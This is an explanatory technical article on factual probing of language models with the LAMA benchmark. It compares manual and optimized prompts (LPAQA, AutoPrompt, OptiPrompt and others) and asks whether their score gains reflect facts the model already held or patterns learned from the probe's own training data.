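# Telling recall from new learning when language models are probed for facts

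## What factual probes measure and why training them causes a problem

A factual probe tests what a language model retains about the world from its training text. The tester gives the model an unfinished statement, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checks whether the word the model ranks most probable is correct. The score is the share of thousands of such statements that the model completes correctly. Researchers soon found they could raise the score by training the probe on other facts. This made the score harder to interpret, because a trained probe can learn some of its answers from its own training data.

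### Models, triples and blanks

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers set the weights of a *pretrained* model by training it on a large body of general text, before anyone adapts it to a particular job.

Most of the early factual probes used BERT, a masked language model that Google released in 2018. During training, its developers hid words at random positions in the text, and the network learned to predict them from the words on both sides. Many other language models predict the next word from only the words before it. The training text was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total. BERT-base, the smaller of the two usual versions, has 110 million weights, and BERT-large has 340 million. The developers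 didn't give BERT a list of facts, but a network can fill gaps in an encyclopedia more accurately if its weights store information about the subjects, such as Dante.

Researchers take the facts for probes from knowledge bases. Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, define a knowledge base as a set of entities, a set of relations and a set of triples, each of which links a subject to an object by a relation. The largest source for probing is Wikidata, a volunteer-edited sister project of Wikipedia. One example of a triple is (Dante, place of birth, Florence). To test a model on these triples, researchers write a template for the relation, such as "X was born in ___", and replace X with each subject in turn. The result is a cloze prompt, a statement with the object left blank. For BERT, a special mask symbol fills the blank, as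 it did in training, so researchers can probe the network without changing it.

### LAMA

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned this into a benchmark called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, drawing on four sources.

| Source | Contents | Facts | BERT-large score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | Places and dates of birth, places of death | 5,527 | 10.5% |
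| T-REx | 41 Wikidata relations | 34,039 | 32.3% |
| ConceptNet | Common-sense statements ("Birds have feathers") | 11,458 | 19.2% |
| SQuAD | Quiz-like questions, reworded as statements | 305 | 17.4% |

Later work has mostly used the T-REx part, which has 41 relations, including *capital of*, *native language* and *record label*. For each relation, Petroni and colleagues took at most 1,000 triples and wrote one template by hand.

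They kept only facts whose object is a single token, that is, one unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a whole word. This allowed answers like "Florence" but excluded "Los Angeles". Producing an answer of several tokens requires extra settings, such as how many partial answers to track, and they did not want those settings to affect the measurement. The models they compared had vocabularies of very different sizes, about 30,000 tokens for BERT and 800,000 for ELMo, so they limited the possible answers to the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models shared.

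Given t(s), the template with the subject s filled in, the model assigns a probability P(w | t(s)) to every token w in the shared vocabulary. Its answer is the token with the highest probability. The fact scores 1 if that token is the object in the triple, and 0 otherwise. Petroni and colleagues call this measure precision at one. When a subject has several correct objects, as Kenya does for diplomatic relations, they removed the correct objects other than the one being tested from the candidates before ranking. The score for a relation is the average over its facts, and the overall score is the average over relations, so a relation with 225 facts counts as much as one with nearly 1,000.

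Nearly correct answers score nothing. BERT-large got no credit for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence, because it gave Rome a very slightly higher probability. It also got no credit for placing the English bulldog among "dogs", where the triple has "dog", or for putting the Australian politician Gordon Scholes in the "Labour" party, which spells its name "Labor". On T-REx as a whole, BERT-base scored 31.1%, while a rule that always gave each relation's most frequent object in the test would score 22.0%.

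### Why the score looked like a lower bound

While writing the templates, Petroni and colleagues noticed that a different wording improved results for some relations and worsened them for others. They argued that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on what a model knows. They compared this to querying an ordinary knowledge base for *is-working-for* when it stores the relation as *works-for*. The query returns nothing, so the knowledge base would score zero even though it contains all the facts.

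*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) explains how the same thing could happen in a language model. If the model has seen a fact in a different kind of sentence, such as "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii", the prompt "Barack Obama was born in ___" may fail to bring it out. The paper's example is DirectX, which is Microsoft software. Given "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft second. Given "___ released the DirectX", which is worse English, it ranked Microsoft first. It also ranked Microsoft first for "DirectX is created by ___", but only just ahead of Intel. A tester who tried only the original wording would have recorded that BERT did not know who made DirectX.

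In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to comparisons between models. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored about five points below BERT in their tests, but they declined to conclude that RoBERTa knew less.

Petroni and colleagues define knowing a fact as completing its cloze statement correctly. Taken literally, this means a model that misses the blank does not know the fact, so the score cannot underestimate what the model knows. The claim that the score is a lower bound needs a different definition, in which a model knows a fact if its weights hold it and some other wording would elicit it. The claim also needs more support than the DirectX case, which shows that a miss is weak evidence of ignorance. For the score to be a lower bound, every hit must also be good evidence that the weights held the fact.

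This is at least plausible with a manual prompt, because the prompt was not trained on any data, so the answer must come from the model's weights or the prompt's words. Even so, Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT-large might be getting answers right only because certain subjects and objects often occur together in text. They also found that BERT-large did better on facts whose object appeared often in its training text, but not on facts whose subject did. If the model were recalling facts about particular people and places, we would expect the subject's frequency to matter more.

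### Other facts as training data

If a poor prompt hides facts, finding a better one requires example facts to try prompts on, and LAMA supplies only test facts. Jiang and colleagues therefore collected about 950 training subject-object pairs per relation from Wikidata, excluding any in LAMA's T-REx part, and selected the wordings that produced the most correct answers. Shin and colleagues gathered up to 1,000 facts per relation, also excluding test facts, and used a search algorithm to build each prompt token by token. Both methods produce optimized prompts, which are chosen or trained to raise accuracy on the training facts.

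Scores on LAMA went up, and both groups interpreted the rise as evidence of knowledge the models already stored. Jiang and colleagues wrote of a "tighter lower bound" on what the models know. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT "contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated". Safavi and Koutra, reviewing the field a year later, wrote that cloze probing in general rests on the working assumption that better performance implies more knowledge in the pretrained model.

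Once a probe has training data, that assumption depends on another one, which Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, stated. Researchers had assumed that nobody could predict a fact from facts about other entities alone. In their example, showing a probe that Dante was born in Florence should not help it name the birthplace of the English poet John Donne.

Factual probing assumed only that facts of the *same* relation are independent, so that knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help predict another's. Facts of different relations do bear on one another. Anyone who has read that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, and that Honolulu is a city in the USA, can make a good guess at his nationality. Research on knowledge base completion is about such inferences.

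If the facts used to train a probe carry no information about the test answers, training cannot have supplied any of those answers. Correct answers beyond chance must then come from the pretrained model, and a higher score means more recall. If the training facts do carry such information, the score can rise even when the model recalls nothing more than before.

Keeping the test facts out of the training data stops a probe from memorising them, but the probe can still learn general patterns from the training facts. If most of the training facts for a relation have the same object, the probe can learn to favour that object and so do well on unseen facts. In ordinary machine learning, a good score on unseen items is a sign that the system has learned the general pattern, as intended. In factual probing, learning the pattern is a problem because the probe is meant to measure what the language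 model already knows.

Birthplaces are about the best case for the assumption. On *place of birth*, Shin and colleagues' optimized prompt scored 19.9%, against 21.1% for the manual one, so training on 1,000 facts did not improve the score. They explain that "was born in" is already a good prompt, which is fair, but other people's birthplaces also reveal little about where a given person was born. On *continent*, the same method raised the score from 25.4% to 70.4%. According to Zhong and colleagues, 72% of the facts for that relation have the same object, Antarctica, so a handful of training examples would be enough to suggest that answer.

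### Elicitation and teaching

*Elicitation* means getting a model to produce a fact that its weights held before anyone built the probe. *Teaching* means supplying information, through the probe's training data or the prompt, that lets the model answer without having held the fact. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) draws the same contrast for fine-tuning, the further training of a model's weights, which may surface existing abilities or impart new ones.

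*Country of citizenship* gives a fairly clear case of elicitation. LAMA's manual template is "X is ___ citizen", which naturally calls for an adjective, but the answer in the triple is the name of a country. For Jens Evensen, a citizen of Norway, BERT-base answered "Danish". It scored 0.0% over all 966 facts with this template and 41.5% with "X is a citizen of ___", which Jiang and colleagues' method had selected. The new wording names no country, and by Zhong and colleagues' figures, always answering with the most common country would get only about a tenth of these facts right. BERT probably held many of the facts already, but the old template kept it from producing them. Jiang and colleagues' method did choose the new wording for its accuracy on training facts, but a choice among a few dozen ready-made sentences can convey little information about the citizenship of hundreds of people.

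The *genre* relation is an example of teaching. The manual prompt "X plays ___ music" scored 0.8%, while a prompt found by Shin and colleagues' search, "X freaking genre orchestra fiction acid ___", scored 55.3%. Zhong and colleagues found that BERT completed the second prompt with "jazz" more than 95% of the time, regardless of the subject. Jazz is the right answer for about 55% of the test facts, so that one word accounts for almost all of the score. Shin and colleagues had tried to keep the search from writing common answers into the prompt by barring proper nouns and any word that occurred as an answer in the training data. The search still found a string of other words with the same effect, and it is not clear why that string works. The preference for "jazz" came from the training data, and it produces the right answer even for a jazz musician about whom BERT's weights hold nothing.

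A correct answer is often consistent with both recall and new learning. BERT-large ranked Antarctica first when Petroni and colleagues used the manual prompt "Bailey Peninsula is located in ___". Suppose an optimized prompt for *continent* also produces Antarctica. The model may have recalled where the peninsula is, or the prompt may have produced the relation's usual answer, as it would for almost any subject. This second possibility is real, because two different optimized prompts drew "Antarctica" from BERT-base for Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, where the manual prompt had at least drawn "Wales". Only wrong answers like this reveal the default, and a benchmark that counts correct answers records Bailey Peninsula as knowledge either way. Zhong and colleagues conceded that their own analysis could not tell which route led to a particular prediction. Two years later, *Give Me the Facts!*,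 a survey of factual probing by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), still called it unclear whether optimized prompts owe their gains to new knowledge leaking into the model.

Recall and new learning can also mix within a single fact, when the model already holds part of it and the training data supplies the rest. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model during fine-tuning on medical terms and their catalogue codes. The model was fastest to learn pairs that it already knew weakly before fine-tuning but could not reliably recall. The study suggests that for these pairs, fine-tuning may have strengthened an existing association instead of creating a new one.

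## How prompts were searched for and trained, and what they scored

Between 2019 and 2021, several groups replaced LAMA's manual prompts with optimized ones. Among their methods, LPAQA selects from ordinary English phrases, AutoPrompt builds a prompt out of single tokens, and OptiPrompt trains vectors that need not match any word. All three leave BERT's weights unchanged and use the same prompt, or set of prompts, for every subject of a relation.

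These scores come from small, older models, mostly BERT-base, and don't show how much a current model knows. The sensitivity to wording that motivated the work persists in newer models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording only the wrong options in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, lowered the accuracy of models with 1 to 8 billion weights by about 12 to 13%. It also found that frontier models are sensitive to phrasing.

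### LPAQA: choosing among phrases

Jiang and colleagues released their prompts as the LM Prompt And Query Archive (LPAQA). They collected candidate prompts for each relation by mining and paraphrasing.

The mining method searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both names in a known subject-object pair. The words between the names often express the relation, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields the template "X was born in Y". This doesn't work for "The capital of France is Paris", where the most important word comes before both names. For sentences like this, the method used a parser to find the grammatical links between words and kept the stretch of text that covers the links from one name to the other, which gives "capital of X is Y". Mining also picks up some useless templates, such as "X, Y".

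To paraphrase a prompt, they translated it from English into German in seven ways, translated each result back in seven ways, and kept the versions with the highest round-trip probability. In their example, "X shares a border with Y" could become "X has a common border with Y" or "X adjoins Y".

LPAQA keeps up to 40 candidate prompts from each source and measures how often each one leads BERT to the correct object on the training facts. Its simplest form uses only the prompt with the highest training accuracy. Another form averages the log probabilities that BERT gives under several of the best prompts. The most elaborate form, the weighted ensemble, gives each prompt its own weight and trains the weights to raise the probability of the correct objects.

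On BERT-base, the best single prompts scored 34.1%, compared with 31.1% for the manual ones, and the best weighted ensemble scored 39.6%. Scores on some relations rose far more. For *religion*, "X who converted to ___" scored 60 points higher than the manual "X is affiliated with the ___ religion". For the position someone plays on a team, changing "plays in ___ position" to "plays at ___ position" added 23 points.

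Jiang and colleagues also calculated an "oracle" score, which counts a fact as correct if any candidate prompt gets it right. It was 52.6%, but reaching it in practice would require knowing in advance which prompt to trust for each fact. They saw the gap between 39.6% and 52.6% as room for better ways of combining prompts. Some of the gap may be luck, because dozens of prompts give BERT dozens of chances at each fact.

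They also tried writing new prompts using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. They found this unstable, and the prompts were often unnatural English. AutoPrompt uses the same idea but doesn't require natural English.

### AutoPrompt: replacing one token at a time

In Shin and colleagues' method, a prompt consists of the subject, a fixed number of *trigger tokens* and the blank for the answer. Each trigger token starts as BERT's mask symbol, and the search then replaces them one at a time.

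The search relies on the way BERT reads text. BERT turns each token into a vector, which in BERT-base is a list of 768 numbers, and computes everything else from these vectors. One step of the search runs as follows:

1. Put a batch of training subjects into the prompt and compute the log probability that BERT gives to the correct objects.
2. Pick a slot and compute the gradient of this log probability with respect to the slot's vector. The gradient gives, for each of the 768 numbers, how fast the log probability would change if that number rose slightly.
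3. For every token in the vocabulary, multiply its vector by the gradient, number by number, and add up the products. The sum estimates how good the token would be in this slot. Keep the tokens with the highest estimates.
4. Put each of these candidates into the slot, run BERT on another batch of training facts, and keep the one that gives the correct objects the highest probability.

The estimates for the whole vocabulary take about as much computing as a single training step. They are rough, because a gradient gives the effect of small changes and replacing one word with another is a large change. The last step is therefore to test the candidates directly.

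Shin and colleagues used 80% of the facts they had collected to search for prompts. They used the other 20%, the development facts, to pick the best prompt found during the search. Most relations had 1,000 facts in total, but *capital of* had only 310.

AutoPrompt's prompts scored 42.9% on LAMA with five trigger tokens and 43.3% with seven. Zhong and colleagues later reran the published five-token prompts and measured 42.2%. They suspected that the scores differed because the two groups had used slightly different vocabularies. All three scores are higher than that of LPAQA's best ensemble, even though AutoPrompt uses only one prompt per relation.

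Shin and colleagues' training facts came from a slightly different distribution than LAMA's test facts, so they also set aside some of their own facts as a second test. On LAMA, the five-token prompts beat the manual ones by 12 points. On the second test, whose facts came from the same source as the training facts, they won by 19 points, 45.4% against 26.4%. We would expect this larger gap if the prompts had partly learned how answers are distributed in the training data. The evidence is weak, though, because the manual prompts scored lower on the second test and so left more room for improvement.

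### OptiPrompt: training vectors

AutoPrompt's slots can hold only tokens from BERT's vocabulary. BERT itself doesn't need this restriction, since it computes with vectors and can process any list of 768 numbers. Zhong and colleagues called the restriction "suboptimal and artificial". In their method, OptiPrompt, the slots hold vectors that training can set to any values:

X V₁ V₂ V₃ V₄ V₅ ___

For each relation, they trained the vectors to minimise this loss function:

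L = −(1/N) Σ log P(o | t(s))

The sum runs over the N training pairs of a subject s and an object o. As before, t(s) is the prompt with the subject filled in, and P(o | t(s)) is the probability BERT gives the correct object. A fact contributes about 4.6 to the sum if that probability is 1%, and about 0.7 if it is 50%.

Zhong and colleagues trained the prompt vectors by gradient descent. The program computes the loss on 16 facts, changes every number in the vectors slightly to lower that loss, and goes on to the next 16. They made ten passes through the training facts, which came from data that Shin and colleagues had collected. For a relation with the full 1,000 facts, that data has 800 for training and 200 for development.

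AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both optimize prompts to give the correct objects in the training data a high probability, but they differ in which prompts they can reach. OptiPrompt is also faster because it changes all the slots in each update and has no candidate tokens to test.

OptiPrompt scored 47.6% on LAMA with five randomly initialized vectors and 48.1% with ten. The best version scored 48.6%. It had one vector for each token of the manual prompt, in the same position, and each vector started as a copy of that token's vector.

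### Other trained prompts

*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, divides work on optimizing prompts for facts into searching for discrete templates, training continuous ones, and combining several prompts in an ensemble. In *Learning How to Ask*, Qin and Eisner (2021) combined continuous prompts with ensembles. For each relation, they started with LPAQA's mined prompts, about 28 on average, turned every word into a trainable vector, and trained all the vectors jointly with a weight for each prompt. One version also adjusted the vectors that BERT computes for the prompt at each of its inner layers.

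That version scored 50.7% on BERT-base, and training only the input vectors gave 48.8%. The vectors mattered much more than the weights. On BERT-large, training the weights alone raised the score from 39.4% to 40.0%, while training the vectors alone raised it to 50.7%. Qin and Eisner also replaced every word of the mined prompts with random numbers. These prompts scored 0.7% on BERT-base before training and 48.1% after. Qin and Eisner concluded that the knowledge in language models is "cheap to elicit". The result could also mean that the score came almost entirely from the training facts and that the original words hardly mattered.

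Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced P-tuning in *GPT Understands, Too*. They worried that prompt vectors trained separately would fit together poorly, so they trained a small additional network to generate all the vectors as a sequence. After training, they could discard the network and keep only the vectors. P-tuning scored 48.3% on BERT-base, almost the same as OptiPrompt.

Liu and colleagues also tested much larger models, including MegatronLM, which has 11 billion weights and predicts each word from the words before it. They used a smaller test of about 29,000 facts whose answers are a single token in every model's vocabulary. With manual prompts, MegatronLM scored 23.1% and BERT-base scored 31.7%. With P-tuning, MegatronLM scored 64.2% and BERT-base scored 52.3%. A model a hundred times the size of BERT-base is unlikely to have retained fewer facts. The manual prompts probably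 suited MegatronLM badly, for example because it cannot use any words after the blank. Some of its 41-point gain therefore probably came from drawing out facts it already held, but the scores don't show how much.

Haviv, Berant and Globerson (2021), in *BERTese*, changed each question separately. They trained one copy of BERT to rewrite the manual prompt, with the subject already in it, and passed the result to an unchanged copy for the answer. Extra loss terms kept the rewritten prompt close to real tokens and made sure it contained one blank. Many of the changes look trivial. The rewriter replaced "was" with "is" or "a" with "the", and in a question about the name of Istanbul's Hezarfen Airfield it replaced "airfield" with the more common word "airport". Each of these changes corrected BERT's answer.

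BERTese scored 38.3%, lower than the other trained prompts. Haviv and colleagues pointed out that it still beat a copy of BERT whose weights they had fine-tuned on the same facts, which scored 36%. That comparison depends heavily on how well the fine-tuning went, since Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT of the same size and reached 51.9% on a somewhat smaller test set. Unlike a fixed prompt, BERTese uses a rewriter that is itself a BERT and sees the subject, so a correct answer could in principle come partly from facts or patterns in the rewriter's own weights.

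### One relation through all the methods

These are the prompts each method produced for *country of citizenship*, with the accuracy Zhong and colleagues measured for each on BERT-base and the answer for the Norwegian Jens Evensen.

| Method | Prompt | Accuracy | Answer for Jens Evensen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | X is ___ citizen | 0.0% | Danish |
| LPAQA | X is a citizen of ___ | 41.5% | Sweden |
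| AutoPrompt | X m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ___ | 45.8% | Norway |
| OptiPrompt | X V₁ ___ V₂ | 47.1% | Norway |

Most of the improvement came with LPAQA's prompt, which a person could have written in a few seconds. The other two methods added a total of 5.6 points, or about 54 of the 966 people in the test.

AutoPrompt's prompt partly makes sense. The words "internationally representing" lead naturally to a country, and "badminton" may suggest athletes, who represent countries. It's harder to explain "m³" and "pieces".

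OptiPrompt's two vectors started as the vectors for "is" and "citizen", and the blank stayed between them, so the final prompt has the same layout as the manual prompt that scored zero. Training changed only the 1,536 numbers in the two vectors, which was enough to make BERT fill the blank with countries and get nearly half of them right.

BERT's answers for Evensen went from the wrong kind of word to a neighbouring country and then to the right one, Norway. Zhong and colleagues also fitted a simple word-counting classifier to the same training facts. It contains no language model and uses only which words in people's names tend to go with which countries, but it also answered Norway. AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt may have brought out what BERT had retained about Evensen, or they may have picked up a similar pattern in names from the training facts.

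### Overall scores and an exception

Zhong and colleagues compared the methods on all 41 relations and also split them into three groups. In a one-to-one relation, each subject has its own object, as with countries and capitals. In a many-to-one relation, such as *place of birth*, many subjects share an object. In a many-to-many relation, such as *shares border with*, one subject can also have several objects. The LPAQA row gives results for the single best prompts, not the ensemble.

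| Method | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | All relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 68.0% | 32.4% | 24.7% | 31.1% |
| LPAQA | 65.0% | 35.9% | 27.9% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 58.0% | 46.5% | 34.0% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 59.6% | 54.1% | 40.1% | 48.6% |

Overall, each method beats the one before it. On one-to-one relations the manual prompts win, and OptiPrompt, the best method overall, is more than eight points behind. This group contains only two relations, *capital* and its inverse *capital of*, and most of the loss comes from *capital of*, where the manual prompt scored 73.8% and OptiPrompt 56.7%. On *capital* they nearly tied, at 62.1% and 61.3%. (The two OptiPrompt figures average 59.0%, slightly less than the 59.6% that Zhong and colleagues give for the group.)

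Zhong and colleagues suggest that very few prompts work well for one-to-one relations and that a search with random starting values or random steps has trouble finding them. Training on some facts in a one-to-one relation may also teach a prompt little about the others. If optimized prompts succeed on other relations partly because of patterns in the training data, they would lose that advantage here.

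Two relations are too few to settle this. "X is the capital of ___" is already a clear prompt, which left little room for improvement, and *capital of* had less than a third of the usual training data. The result still shows that training a prompt can make it worse at bringing out facts, since BERT no longer gave many answers that it clearly had stored.

The gains were also uneven across relations. The manual prompt scored below 1% on five of them (*citizenship*, *religion*, *genre*, *occupation* and *position played on a team*). By Zhong and colleagues' per-relation figures, these five account for more than a third of OptiPrompt's total gain over the manual prompts. A large part of the overall improvement therefore comes from replacing a few templates that hardly worked. That doesn't mean the new prompts elicited facts the model already knew, because the five include *genre*, where AutoPrompt's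 gain came almost entirely from the word "jazz".

### Why the scores do not show where a gain came from

From LPAQA to OptiPrompt, methods allowed much more freedom to fit the prompt to the training facts. Picking a single prompt with LPAQA means choosing from a few dozen phrases. AutoPrompt fills five slots from a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² combinations. OptiPrompt with five vectors has 3,840 adjustable numbers per relation. Qin and Eisner's ensembles have roughly 100,000, or more than a million when the inner layers are also adjusted. The number of training facts stayed at about a thousand or fewer.

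This freedom makes it easier to bring out facts BERT already holds and to absorb patterns from the training facts, so both explanations predict the steady rise from 31.1% to 48.6%.

The loss depends only on the probability of the correct objects, so it doesn't separate recall from new learning either. A prompt can raise that probability by resembling the sentences that stated the facts in BERT's original training data, by making a relation's majority answer more probable for every subject, or by linking parts of names to particular answers, as the word-counting classifier does. Gradient descent will move the prompt toward whichever of these lowers the loss.

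A prompt can also supply a type cue, information about what kind of answer the tester wants. LAMA uses the same manual prompt, "X is located in ___", for four relations, whose answers are countries, continents, administrative regions and other locations, so the prompt doesn't show which kind of place counts as correct. The answer "Wales" for Snowdon was reasonable, but it scored zero because the triple has "Europe". Optimizing a prompt on *continent* facts can add the cue that the answers are continents. BERT may still need knowledge from pretraining to pick the right continent, so a correct answer can depend on both the prompt's training data and the pretrained weights.

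Liu and colleagues showed how much such wording can matter even without trained vectors. On the *country* relation, BERT-base scored 31.3% with "X is located in ___" and 31.4% with "X is located in which country? ___". Adding one word, to make "X is located in which country? In ___", raised the score to 51.1%. AutoPrompt's string of trigger tokens, found by a search over a thousand facts, scored 51.0%, no better than this slightly odd English question. It is therefore plausible that much of AutoPrompt's gain on this relation came from a better question. OptiPrompt reached 57.8%, and the comparison does not explain its lead of about seven points.

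Liu and colleagues concluded that P-tuning brings out stored knowledge rather than teaching the model new facts. They reasoned that it leaves the model's weights unchanged and that many facts can only be stored, not inferred. However, the trained vectors can also store information. They can't hold a separate entry for every test fact, because those facts weren't used in training, but they could easily hold a few common answers.

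Even a one-word change to a prompt can carry this kind of information. LPAQA's prompt for *position held*, "X has the position of a ___", differs from the manual one only by the word "a". According to Zhong and colleagues, that word made BERT answer "bishop", the most common answer in the training data, for 51% of the subjects instead of 10%. "Bishop" is the correct answer for 27% of the subjects in the test. A method that only chooses among English phrases can therefore still favour phrases that happen to suit the training data's common answers.

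Reading the prompts doesn't settle whether their scores reflect recall or new learning. Qin and Eisner tried to interpret the vectors they had trained for the relation between musicians and their instruments by finding the English word closest to each vector. Most of the words were related to music, but they didn't form meaningful phrases, and Qin and Eisner could not say why they would lead BERT to name an instrument.

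The training may have helped mostly with common answers. Jiang and colleagues calculated a second version of their scores in which every distinct answer counts equally, however many facts it appears in. By this measure, their best ensemble gained 3.8 points over the manual prompts, compared with 8.5 points by the usual measure. However, they noted that they had trained the ensemble weights on individual facts, which favours the usual measure.

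For a stricter check, Qin and Eisner split the facts again so that no object in the test data occurred as an answer in the training data. A prompt then gains nothing from learning which answers are common. On BERT-base, trained prompts still scored higher than LPAQA's, 23.0% against 18.9%, but this gain of 4.1 points is about a quarter of the 16.6-point gain on the ordinary split. Qin and Eisner took the result as a sign that their method generalises to new answers. It also suggests that much of the larger gain depended on having seen the answers before. The comparison probably exaggerates how much, because training on one set of answers can bias a prompt against all others, including ones that BERT would otherwise have recalled.

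## How many test facts the training data alone can predict

To find out how much a probe could learn from its training facts, Zhong and colleagues fitted two simple statistical predictors, without a language model, to the facts that Shin and colleagues had collected for AutoPrompt. They then tested the predictors on LAMA. The predictors had never processed Wikipedia or any other text, and none of their training facts appears in LAMA.

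If facts of the same relation carried no information about one another, the two predictors could only guess at random among about 21,000 tokens and would score close to 0%. They scored 17.3% and 24.6%, which disproves the independence assumption. BERT-base scored 31.1% with the manual prompts.

### The two predictors

The majority-answer predictor ignores the subject. For each relation r, it estimates P(o | r), the share of training facts for r that have the object o, and always predicts the object with the largest share. For *native language*, that object is French, which is correct for about 60% of the facts.

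The other predictor is a Naive Bayes classifier, the word-counting method that answered "Norway" for Jens Evensen. It starts from the same shares and adjusts them for each token in the subject's name. For a subject s whose name consists of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, Zhong and colleagues print the formula as

P(o | s, r) = P(o | r) × P(o | w₁) × … × P(o | wₙ)

and estimate each of the later factors as

P(o | wᵢ) = (count(o, wᵢ) + 1) / Σ (count(o, w) + 1)

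Here count(o, w) is the number of times the token w occurs in the names of training subjects whose object is o, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The predictor picks the object with the highest product. The method is "naive" because it treats each token as a separate piece of evidence and ignores token order.

This formula seems to differ from textbook Naive Bayes only in its label. It has P(o | w) where the textbook version multiplies terms of the form P(w | o), the probability of a word given the object. But the fraction holds the object fixed and sums over words, which is the usual way to estimate P(w | o). Actually using P(o | w) would be a different method, which counts an object's overall frequency again with every word.

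Suppose, as an invented example, that the relation *member of* has nine training facts. Six subjects are countries with one-word names (Norway, Italy, Spain, France, Canada and Turkey), and their object is NATO. The other three are the Ghana, Jordan and Oman Football Associations, and their object is FIFA, football's world governing body. The test subject is the Malta Football Association. The vocabulary, including "Malta", has 12 distinct words. The NATO names contain 6 words in total, so the denominator for NATO is 6 + 12 = 18. The FIFA names contain 9 words, so the denominator for FIFA is 9 + 12 = 21.

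| | Count with NATO | Factor for NATO | Count with FIFA | Factor for FIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training facts | 6 of 9 | 6/9 | 3 of 9 | 3/9 |
| Malta | 0 | 1/18 | 0 | 1/21 |
| Football | 0 | 1/18 | 3 | 4/21 |
| Association | 0 | 1/18 | 3 | 4/21 |
| Product | | 0.00011 | | 0.00058 |

FIFA scores about five times as high as NATO, although NATO is the majority answer. The count for "Malta" is zero for both answers, which would make both products zero. Adding one to every count, called add-one smoothing, prevents this.

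### What they scored

The first column below comes from a separate table in the same paper, where Zhong and colleagues list a "majority" score of 22.0% instead of 17.3%.

| Relations | "Majority" in the separate table | Majority answer from training facts | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Many-to-one | 23.9% | 23.2% | 28.6% |
| Many-to-many | 22.0% | 11.0% | 21.8% |
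| All | 22.0% | 17.3% | 24.6% |

They don't explain the difference, but the 22.0% is almost certainly the baseline from Petroni and colleagues, which uses the most common answer in the *test* data. Its four figures (1.78, 23.85, 21.95 and 22.03) match the column after rounding. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), who also built a test with evened-out answers, found in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that the most common answer to each relation covers 22.04% of LAMA's facts on average.

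A probe has no access to the test answers, so 17.3% is the better estimate of what it could gain by learning one answer per relation. The 22.0% is the highest score possible with one fixed answer per relation. Nearly all of the gap comes from the many-to-many relations, where the most common answer in the training data is often not the most common in the test data.

Always giving each relation's most common answer works unusually well on LAMA's T-REx part, where it scores 22.0%. On the Google-RE part, Petroni and colleagues' baseline scored only 4.4%. Jiang and colleagues found that the T-REx score falls to 2.2% when every distinct answer counts equally. BERT-base with the manual prompts falls only from 31.1% to 22.8%, so it is doing much more than repeating one common answer per relation.

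On one-to-one relations, both predictors scored almost zero. This supports the suggestion that optimized prompts did worse than manual ones on these relations partly because the training facts had no pattern to exploit.

### Football associations and car names

Naive Bayes scored 7.3 points higher than the majority answer overall, and more than a third of that gain came from two of the 41 relations. The score rose from 2.2% to 59.6% on *member of* and from 8.9% to 62.0% on *manufacturer*.

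Zhong and colleagues explain the *member of* result by the football cue from the invented example. The predictor appears to have learned that a subject with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, probably belongs to FIFA. This one association predicts many of the answers. BERT, queried with LPAQA's prompt, scored 57.3% on the relation, slightly less than the word-count predictor.

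For *manufacturer*, the name usually contains the answer. The predictor learned that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. It has no general rule for copying a word out of the name, so it has to learn each brand separately from the training facts. It got the BMW E9 right but gave Honda as the maker of the Porsche Cayenne, probably because Porsche was rare or missing in its training data.

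A predictor that could learn to copy would score above 24.6% from the same training data, since about 81% of LAMA's *manufacturer* questions have the answer inside the subject's name. Zhong and colleagues also suspected that the data held patterns too subtle for word counts to find.

### Names that BERT can already interpret

A language model can use clues in names to guess answers without any training facts. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) compares it to a quiz contestant who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais spoke French. The answer is less impressive because Jean is a typical French name. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the contestant wrongly says "Italian".

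BERT-base gave the same two answers. It also assigned Albanian to Orane Demazis, Spanish to Sylvia Lopez and English to Annick Alane, all of them French-speaking actors, so its correct answer for Marais is weak evidence that its weights stored anything about him. These answers came from a manual prompt, which means that a probe with no training data can also credit a model with facts it never stored.

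Poerner and colleagues measured how much helpful names matter by using two filters to delete questions that contain them. The remaining questions form LAMA-UHN, short for "unhelpful names".

1. The string filter deletes a question if the answer appears inside the subject's name, as in "Apple Watch" and "Apple". This removed 12% of all questions, including 75% of those for *named after*.
2. The person-name filter covers relations about people's languages, countries, and places of birth and death. It splits the name into words and gives BERT a prompt such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the correct answer is among BERT's top three for any part of the name, the filter deletes the question. It removed more than half of the questions for *native language*, *country of citizenship* and *languages spoken*.

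On the T-REx and Google-RE parts together, BERT-base's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. It fell much more on some relations, from 85.6% to 31.4% on *manufacturer* and from 72.2% to 45.8% on *native language*. The question counts imply that BERT-base had answered nearly 99% of the deleted *manufacturer* questions correctly.

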